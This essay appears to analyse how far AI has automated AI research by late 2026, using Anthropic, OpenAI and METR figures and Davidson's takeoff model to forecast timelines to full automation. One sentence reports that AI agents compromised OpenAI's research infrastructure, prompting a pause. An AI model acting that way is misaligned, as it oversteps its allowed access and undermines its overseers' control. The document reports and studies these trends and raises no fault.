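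Anthropic gives a much lower figure for research and development as a whole, estimating that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through assistance and collaboration, to work that AI leads and finally work that it does entirely alone. Work counts as "led" by AI when AI can complete most of it from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone.

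To produce the ratings, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the rating.

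Anthropic's model therefore graded its own contribution, and it could have the same blind spots when grading as when investigating. If Claude overrates its own independence, that would raise the figure. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check measurements like this.

The steep rise also partly reflects where the threshold for "led" work is set. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work. If much of that work was just below the threshold in February, a modest gain in reliability could have pushed a large part of it above the threshold within months. Moving from supervised to unsupervised work is a separate step, and Claude still scored zero on unsupervised work.

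### OpenAI, Google and the Bun rewrite

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. It costs OpenAI less than that to serve its own staff, but use on this scale when chips are scarce suggests that the company finds the work valuable.

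Running time is a poor measure of how much human work the agents replaced, because several agents may try the same thing and one may spend hours on a mistake. How often people had to step in is a better measure. Over the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Use of agents had grown in every category of research work since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

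AI agents have clearly replaced some human work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Staff report that agents are now very good at this troubleshooting. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements.

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 90%, because agents could not yet carry out long tasks and much AI-written code came from completing lines that a programmer had begun.

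More recent data from Google and OpenAI suggest that tests overstate what AI does in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI's time horizon inside each company, meaning the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, with the horizon predicted on METR's scale from the same models' benchmark scores. The predicted horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would imply.

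Part of this difference comes from how the comparison was made. The predicted horizons extend beyond the range METR can measure, and METR's human times are long because its testers don't know the projects. But if the factor of 33 is roughly right, it equals about five doublings, or 21 months at the pace since 2023. Progress on real research work would then be almost two years behind progress on the tests, and the gap would be widening if Naam is right about the slower growth.

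AI's largest achievements in real software come where the work resembles a test. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude rewrote the original's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days under one engineer's supervision, or almost 50,000 lines a day. Few teams could have attempted this by hand while maintaining the product. The project also suits AI unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do and makes mistakes easy to detect, whereas research has no finished version to compare with.

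### What controlled trials found

Neither tests nor company records show how long the same people would have taken without AI. The best-known attempt to find out, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), is now mainly of historical interest. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR asked 16 developers to list tasks in software projects they had worked on for years, then randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid the use of AI.

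The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They were experts working on large projects they knew well, where they needed little help and had high standards, and they were using models with time horizons of about an hour. The result is almost no evidence about the AI of late 2026, but the gap between what the developers believed and what happened remains a reason to distrust self-reports.

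In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with more developers and better tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because some developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use AI for.

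Since AI became so useful that developers refused to work without it, the evidence has come mostly from surveys. The AI Futures Project cites one in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed. The group thinks this implies a much smaller gain for research as a whole, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

Speeding up coding speeds up a researcher's work as a whole by less. If a researcher spends 40% of the week coding and AI doubles the speed of that part, the week's work takes 80% as long, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67 times.

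### Three shares that are easily confused

The share of code that AI writes, the share of work it leads and the share of tasks it automates can differ greatly within the same company in the same month.

| Share | What it counts | Latest figure at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Code contributions that Claude produced | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Work led | Research and development in which people only supervise Claude | 26% (August 2026) |
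| Tasks automated | Work that AI could take over from people entirely | Not measured |

AI can raise its share of code without replacing any human work. If engineers write as much by hand as before and Claude adds nine times as much on top, its share is 90%. Anthropic reports 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Even if Claude wrote about 98% of that code, people would still be writing about as much per engineer as the 2024 total. Much of the extra code presumably does things that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as trying out an idea that will probably fail.

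The share of work led by AI is closer to what Davidson meant, because it covers planning, analysis and running experiments as well as coding. It can overstate the share AI could automate, because people supervise the work and their supervision may be essential. It can also understate that share, because Davidson allowed a year for reorganisation and Anthropic may not yet have reorganised some of the work Claude could take over.

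OpenAI points out that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. If AI takes over half of what researchers did in 2025, they may spend all their time on the other half. A 2027 survey of their working day could then find little automation, even though AI had automated half of their 2025 work. Davidson avoided this problem by fixing the weights of tasks in a single base year, but a list of tasks from July 2026 reflects work that AI had already changed.

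### Whether research went first

AI is used far more in AI research than in the rest of the economy. Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, while AI revenue that autumn corresponded to at most a few per cent of the world's cognitive work. This difference does not confirm Davidson's expectation about capability, because he also expected laboratories to adopt AI quickly and everyone else to adopt it slowly. It could therefore appear even if AI were equally good at both kinds of work.

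Whether AI's capability in research is ahead of its capability in the wider economy depends on when AI crosses the economy-wide threshold. If Anthropic's index rose in a straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August, it passed 20% around the beginning of July and would have reached nearly 40% in November. That would match Davidson's higher guess for research if AI crossed the economy-wide threshold in November, when the best score on freelance projects reached 41%. If AI crossed it in April, as the tests of office work might suggest, the index was only at about 10% and research was not ahead. If AI crosses it in late 2027, research will be much further ahead than he expected.

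The index comes from one company and differs too much from Davidson's measure to settle this. Davidson's research tasks also include chip design, which Anthropic's sample of model development leaves out. His expectation looks plausible, but the clearest lead so far is in adoption.

### A clock for research alone

The 2023 model separately forecasts how long AI research will take to go from 20% to 100% automatable, with a median of 4.3 years in the simulations and 5 years in Davidson's own view. Anthropic's index passed 20% around the middle of 2026. Counting from then, these forecasts would put full automation of AI research in late 2030 or mid-2031.

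Extrapolating Anthropic's index gives a much earlier date. The index rose about four percentage points a month, and at that rate Claude would lead all of the company's research and development by early 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year.

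| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| S-shaped curve through Anthropic's two figures | 90% of work led in early 2027 |
| Todd's extrapolation | Near full automation by the end of 2027 |
| Straight line through Anthropic's two figures | 100% of work led in early 2028 |
| Fastest tenth of Davidson's simulations (1.6 years or less) | Full automation by early 2028 |
| Median of the simulations (4.3 years) | Full automation in late 2030 |
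| Davidson's own median (5 years) | Full automation in mid-2031 |
| Slowest tenth of the simulations (14.6 years or more) | Full automation in 2041 or later |

The early dates are consistent with the 2023 model. In his post on the draft, Davidson gave a 10% chance that the research-only transition would take less than one year and a 30% chance that it would take less than three years. Finishing by early 2028 would be fast compared with his estimates, but well within the range he thought possible.

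The extrapolations are based on two figures from one company, and the earlier figure is only an upper limit. A straight line and an S-shaped curve fit those two points equally well but reach 90% almost a year apart. Both assume that the remaining work is no harder than the work Claude took over first, although the tests of judgement suggest it is harder. Even an index of 100% would mean only that people supervised everything, not that they were no longer needed. The companies might also deliberately slow down, and Anthropic expects its figures to shift if they coordinate a slowdown.

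The later dates have different weaknesses. The model's medians come from simulations in which algorithms improve much more slowly than they have since 2023. This makes the simulated transition too long if the model is right about how much AI must improve to complete it, though it may be wrong about that too. The transition also covers chip research, which could delay its completion even after AI had taken over all the work on algorithms. Davidson now expects a shorter wait, because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster.

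The starting point is uncertain by at least a year in either direction. If the Claude models of late 2025 could have taken over a fifth of the work after a year of reorganisation, the starting point was late 2025 and the medians give 2030. If AI work does not count while people still need to catch its mistakes, the starting point may not have been reached yet.

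## Whether automated research has sped up AI progress

Automating research shortens the time to cross the gap only if it makes AI improve faster. In the 2023 model, this effect cuts that time by a factor of about 2.5. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work at the leading laboratories, so researchers could start checking whether progress had sped up as the model predicts.

### From a share of tasks to a speed-up

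Davidson's toy formula for economic output also applies to AI research. If AI automates a share x of research tasks, the amount of research done rises by at least the minimum below, and by up to the maximum if laboratories run far more copies of AI than they have staff. A footnote in the Open Philanthropy copy of Davidson's summary gives both limits:

minimum = 1/(1−x)

maximum = 1/(1−x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

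Here ρ is a negative number that measures how easily one task substitutes for another, and values closer to zero mean easier substitution. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum | Maximum | Davidson's guess for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| 26% | 1.35 | 2.5 | |
| 40% | 1.7 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | |

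The 26% row corresponds to the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led in August 2026. Davidson's guesses are just above the minimum, so they allow little extra gain from running many AIs.

The formula gives the amount of research done in a year, but progress in the model depends on how fast the total stock of past research grows. Suppose this stock is 100 units and researchers add 25 a year, so it grows by 25%. If AI doubles the yearly addition to 50, growth jumps to 50%. A year later the stock is 150, and another 50 units add only 33%. The year after that, growth is back to 25%. To keep progress above its old pace, the yearly amount of research has to keep rising. Davidson warns in a footnote that the formula overestimates progress, perhaps significantly, if the effective compute gap is wide. The simulation corrects for this.

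In the 2023 model, equipment and computing power for experiments also limit progress, because a fixed fraction of research tasks is reserved for them. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment could speed up progress in chip research by a factor of about 100 at most.

### What laboratories and their staff report

Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) recommended larger samples, different framing and more finely graded answers for such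 surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

Even an accurate survey would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic argued that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or roughly a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and it understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times as fast.

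| Source of the conversion | Productivity gain needed to double progress | Speed-up from a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 1.8 |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | 8-fold | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | About 40-fold | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that every doubling of productivity speeds up progress by the same factor. The same survey answer can therefore mean that AI had almost doubled the pace of progress or sped it up by less than a third.

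Anthropic's estimate had risen by August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report from that month. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

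The factor of two matters because it is a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, a company meets the policy's threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold, but METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

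OpenAI gives no overall figure for the speedup. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a great deal. The company believes that AI is meaningfully speeding up research, but expects overall progress to rise less than the amount of code or the number of experiments.

### Whether capabilities have risen faster

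Benchmarks avoid some of the problems of self-reports because they measure the finished models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This acceleration came mainly from reasoning models. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. AI was still doing very little research on its own at the time, so capabilities can rise almost twice as fast without much help from automated research.

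METR's assessment of Anthropic looks for a later acceleration. It compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, so its baseline already includes the early reasoning models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which use Anthropic's own version of the index:

| What METR measured | Progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
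|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR offers two explanations for the lower result across all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. Anthropic may also simply have sped up more than the others.

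The estimated speedup depends heavily on when the acceleration is assumed to have begun. After Mythos Preview appeared in April, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, about two months later. At that point, the evidence for a sharp acceleration came largely from one model. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be a fluke and that one data point should hardly change the estimated trend. By October, METR could examine several more months of internal results, including some for unreleased models, which makes a fluke less likely.

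Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out, and adding more models cannot fix this weakness. If models are improving twice as fast only on such tasks, AI's ability to do all cognitive work may be accelerating much less.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI, based on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the total increase. Progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9. AI's contribution would be 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7, which added to the original rate of 1 gives 1.7.

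The 80% figure is a judgement, and METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The strongest alternative explanation is reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 data, argued that time horizons were growing quickly because developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizeable fraction of computing budgets. No slowdown had appeared by October 2026, but the explanation may still account for part of the acceleration.

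METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, but a change in how developers allocate that compute might. If a developer moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning gives better results per FLOP, progress can speed up while total training compute grows at the same rate.

Higher spending is a weaker explanation for the speedup, because Anthropic's spending on computing had grown at a steady rate of about fourfold a year since 2023. That growth helps explain why progress was fast, but computing could explain the speedup only if the growth rate, or how the company used its computers, had changed.

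AI's contribution can also be compared with Davidson's formula, which relates the speed of research to the share that AI has automated. Some AI progress comes from extra chips, so algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than total progress does. Cotra's conversion implies that algorithms provide roughly 60% of progress, so for total progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic research would have to go about 2.2 times as fast. In the formula, that speedup corresponds to AI having automated between 23% and 55% of research, or about half on Davidson's own guesses.

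Claude's 26% share in August is near the bottom of this range. But METR's measurement covers the whole year from October 2025, and Claude led under 1% of the work as late as February. Its average share over that year was probably little more than 10%. For a share of 12%, even the formula's maximum speed-up is less than 1.5.

AI may therefore have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or it may greatly speed up work that people still lead, which an index of AI-led work does not measure. The second explanation is plausible because Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development by August. If that explanation is right, research responds to AI at least as strongly as Davidson assumed, and much of the speed-up comes before AI can take over whole tasks.

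### The dispute over computing power for experiments

An acceleration of 1.7 could be the start of a much larger one, or it could be close to the most that AI labour can achieve with a limited supply of chips. Economists describe this limit with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If the elasticity is zero, a laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. If it is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage.

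How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important to research, and AI then supplies unlimited labour while computing power stays fixed. Under the standard formula, if σ is below one, research can speed up by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
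| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.61 | 3-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | About 30-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Existing estimates cover this entire range. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, gives results ranging from fixed proportions to easy substitution. Economic models of automation typically use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 to 0.67, and Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to 0.67. If the same values apply to experiments, unlimited AI labour would make research two to four times as fast until computing power grew.

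A study by Anthropic illustrates why experiments could be a bottleneck. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. AI can test many ideas cheaply on small models, but finding out whether they work at full size takes large experiments, and adding AI researchers does not make those experiments cheaper.

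Those who expect fast progress have several replies. The AI Futures Project expects better research taste to get more out of each experiment. Lifland adds that a laboratory with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer chips. AI can also reduce the computing time that experiments need. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training would not speed up by as much.

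The reply about research taste holds only if AI gets better at judgement, and the evidence for that is mixed. Claude won the comparison of next steps 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. In 127 other cases where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and Lorica says this finding applies to the next year. This is the best available evidence against an early limit, but laboratories were adding chips rapidly while METR was observing. A case in which a leading laboratory greatly increased its AI labour while its computing power stayed fixed would test the claim much more directly, but nobody has published one yet.

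### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of chips. In his model, this requires AI to improve quickly enough in both *capability* (the share of research tasks it can do) and *efficiency* (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

Efficiency and capability both need to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks, but progress still has to wait for people to do the others. Laboratories get no extra AI labour when only capability improves, because they have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

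Tadepalli measures each as a return on research. A return above one means that each doubling of total research effort yields more than one doubling of the benefit, enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The return on efficiency is

growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with both rates in continuously compounded terms. The capability return comes from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli estimates how work hours are spread across tasks of different lengths, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He then counts only the 46% of horizon growth that earlier research attributes to better software, and gets a return of 3.45.

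Both central estimates are above one, but the estimate for efficiency is only slightly above. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one in 49% of simulations, and the return for efficiency was the lower one in 80% of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced a lasting acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

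The efficiency figure may be out of date, because its main source covers April 2024 to November 2025, before most of the acceleration METR found. In Tadepalli's baseline, the amount of AI work a chip can do grows 2.5-fold a year. If it had grown sixfold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for training efficiency, the return would be about 2.1.

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49% is weak evidence about whether that computing power will run short. He calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so including it would lower the percentage. He also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person, and including that could raise the percentage. In 2023, Davidson gave about a 65% chance that, once AI could do every cognitive task, software progress would temporarily accelerate on roughly fixed hardware.

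The span could be short even if AI progress could not keep accelerating forever without new chips, because the world was still adding chips quickly in 2026 and AI only has to cross a limited gap. If experiments capped the speed-up at threefold, progress could still be fast enough to cross that gap within a few years.

### Deliberate delays

Davidson's probabilities account for ordinary testing and gradual release of new systems, but not for any unusually large effort to slow down because of catastrophic risk, such as delaying deployment by more than six months.

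Anthropic began a small slowdown in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of six weeks.

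A delay can have such a small effect because the company's smaller-scale research continues. Computing power can readily move to other work, as it did at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it placed further restrictions on its Astra models. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.

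Even a complete halt to capability research would delay progress by less than the length of the halt if the laboratory kept acquiring chips, because it would resume the same research with more computing power. In Gan's model of the passage from automated coder to TED-AI, computing power quadruples every year, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research. In this model, a six-week halt at the start would delay TED-AI by about 15 days, and a one-year halt by about five months.

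Lasting limits on research would have a much larger effect. One option from the AI Futures Project would require a laboratory to devote at least 70% of its computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research. That leaves 5% for capability research, compared with 50% in Gan's scenario at full speed. By the same equations, the passage would then take about 33 months instead of 18.

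## How wide the gap between partial and full automation looks now

The time between 20% and 100% automation depends on how much more effective compute full automation needs and how fast effective compute grows. By late 2026 researchers could estimate the growth rate, at about 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Nobody had measured how much more compute was needed, so much of the forecast still depends on Davidson's guess of 4 OOMs. According to the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI's GATE model also depends on the gap between 20% and 100% automation.

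### Where the figure of 4 OOMs came from

Davidson had no direct evidence about the gap. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he combined several indirect comparisons and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Some tasks need much longer practice episodes | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
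| Brain size and ability across animals | About 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Narrower | 4 |

The comparison among people starts from studies suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training compute. On this reasoning, 2 OOMs more training compute would take AI from below most paid work to above nearly all of it.

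Benchmarks suggested a wider gap. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated how GPT models would do on a set of language tests as they grew, and projected that they would pass 90% on the first test some 4 to 5 OOMs before the last. Davidson lowered this to 3 because newer ways of scaling up training get more out of each increase in compute. He then added 2 as a guess at the effect of paid work being much more varied than language tests, which brought the total to 5.

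*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments that Davidson requested before publication, objects to how he combined these figures. The brain comparisons assume that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for AI as for people. Many tasks that people find easy are hard for AI, so the comparisons give only a lower bound. The reviewer argues that averaging several lower bounds makes no sense and that the largest should count most. That would put the gap at 5 OOMs or more, which would take at least 3.6 years to cross at 1.4 OOMs a year.

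### Strong on checkable work, weaker on the rest

AI's development since 2023 supports this objection. Davidson listed features that can make a task easier for AI than for people, such as plentiful examples to learn from, tolerance of errors, and answers that are easier to check than to produce. Checkable answers have mattered a great deal because reinforcement learning requires a way to distinguish good work from bad.

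On the common scale that Ho and colleagues built, the hardest benchmarks of late 2025 were still well beyond the best models. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had scored well. One of the hardest was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on it, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). At the estimated growth rate, effective compute had risen by little more than 1 OOM since late 2025. Yet two months later, METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations that models had designed were useful, and Epoch AI found that no model it tried met its standard for employees.

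The brain comparisons fit this pattern badly because they describe a mind that improves at everything together. Davidson also considered a model that measures ability by a single number. According to the Open Philanthropy copy of his summary, that model gives a span of only 0.5 to 2 years. He discounted the result because AI would probably overtake people at some tasks long before others, as has since happened.

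METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how uneven AI is across domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond the organisation's usual software and research tasks and found that horizons in other domains were also growing exponentially, but differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If every horizon grows tenfold a year, as *METR Time Horizons* estimates for the software tasks, a domain with a horizon 100 times shorter is two years behind, and one with a horizon 1,000 times shorter is three years behind. At the threefold yearly rate from before 2024, the lags would be about four and six years.

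One reason to expect a very wide gap has become weaker. AlphaStar, a system that learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly through reinforcement learning, was about the same size as the first GPT model but took 4 OOMs more compute to train. The reviewer noted that if the hardest jobs needed such training, the extra compute could add to the spread between language tasks and widen the gap beyond 8 OOMs. Reinforcement learning has turned out to need much less compute when it starts from a model already trained on a great deal of text, as the small Claude runs of 2026 show. But much of this success has come on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

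One argument for a narrow gap has also weakened. Davidson thought employers might struggle to automate only part of a job. In his example, the economy consists of 100 basic tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and an employer cannot automate any of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. Employers would then automate very little until AI could do almost everything, after which they would automate all jobs at about the same time. AI companies have not had this difficulty, since Claude helps with most of Anthropic's research and development without doing any of it entirely alone. However, software work may be unusually easy to divide, and Davidson's argument could still hold in other industries, which would be consistent with AI's modest revenue.

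The gap could still be narrow if most of the remaining tasks depend on the same missing ability, such as learning on the job or judging work that has no answer key. A single advance could then let AI automate many kinds of work at once. The reviewer thought that a new prompting strategy or architecture might push AI "rapidly over the finish line", and reasoning models did soon bring a large gain, at least on benchmarks. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a substantial jump in the human range, meaning more than ten years of earlier progress arriving at once.

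### What 4 OOMs would mean for current models

Ho and colleagues' scale makes it easier to picture what 4 OOMs of effective compute would buy. On their average estimate, ten times as much training compute raises capability by 0.39 units. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.05 units. They also fitted a formula that relates capability, C, to METR's time horizon:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

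One unit of capability therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 40. The last column of the table uses the average pace of progress up to late 2025, 0.55 units a year, and leaves out any later acceleration.

| Gap | Capability units | GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps | Growth in time horizon | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4-fold | 0.7 |
| 2 OOMs | 0.8 | 0.7 | 17-fold | 1.4 |
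| 4 OOMs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 300-fold | 2.8 |
| 6 OOMs | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5,000-fold | 4.2 |
| 8 OOMs | 3.1 | 2.9 | 90,000-fold | 5.6 |

Davidson's gap is about one and a half times the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This conversion is uncertain because Ho and colleagues' separate estimates of the capability gained from 4 orders of magnitude more compute range from 1.1 to 1.8 units.

They also extrapolated three years ahead from October 2025, which adds 1.65 units, slightly more than Davidson's gap, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. An AI that could do four months of software work unaided would be extremely useful, but METR's tasks are tidier than real work. If the 33-fold discount that Naam found inside OpenAI applied here, 17 weeks would become about half a week. An AI that could work alone for only that long probably couldn't do all cognitive work, so 4 OOMs looks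 too narrow if the span began in late 2025 and the discount stays that large.

Whether faster algorithmic progress widens the gap depends on the evidence used to estimate it. Davidson relied mostly on how capabilities change as models or brains get larger. New measurements of algorithmic progress don't change that evidence, so the gap should stay the same size and AI should cross it sooner.

People who estimate the distance from the pace of past progress have to convert it into compute, and for them the faster rate does widen the gap. Suppose full automation is two GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps beyond the threshold. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so at Davidson's estimate of 0.5 OOMs a year without AI's help, each jump is 1.2 OOMs and two are 2.4. On Ho and colleagues' figures, two jumps are 5.4 OOMs. The gap in OOMs more than doubles, but the forecast in years stays the same, because two jumps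 take just under four years at 0.55 units a year however many OOMs they contain.

On the other hand, the reviewer pointed out that better algorithms can make each increase in hardware count for more, which Davidson's equation leaves out. Data on language models suggest that multiplying a transformer's compute by 10 has about the same effect as multiplying the compute of an LSTM, the older design it replaced, by 15. A gap of 4 OOMs for the LSTM is then only 3.4 for the transformer, and it would be 2.4 after three advances of that size.

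### Two explanations for an early start

The main estimates of algorithmic progress put a typical Claude model of 2026 between 7e28 and 5e30 FLOP of effective compute. If AI crossed the 20% threshold that year, the threshold is probably closer to 1e30 than to Davidson's 1e32. The table shows the implications for three possible training requirements, again assuming no further acceleration from AI.

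| Requirement for full automation | Gap from 1e30 | Span at 1.4 OOMs a year | If AI crossed 20% in April 2026 | If AI crossed 20% in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e32 | 2 OOMs | 1.4 years | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2028 |
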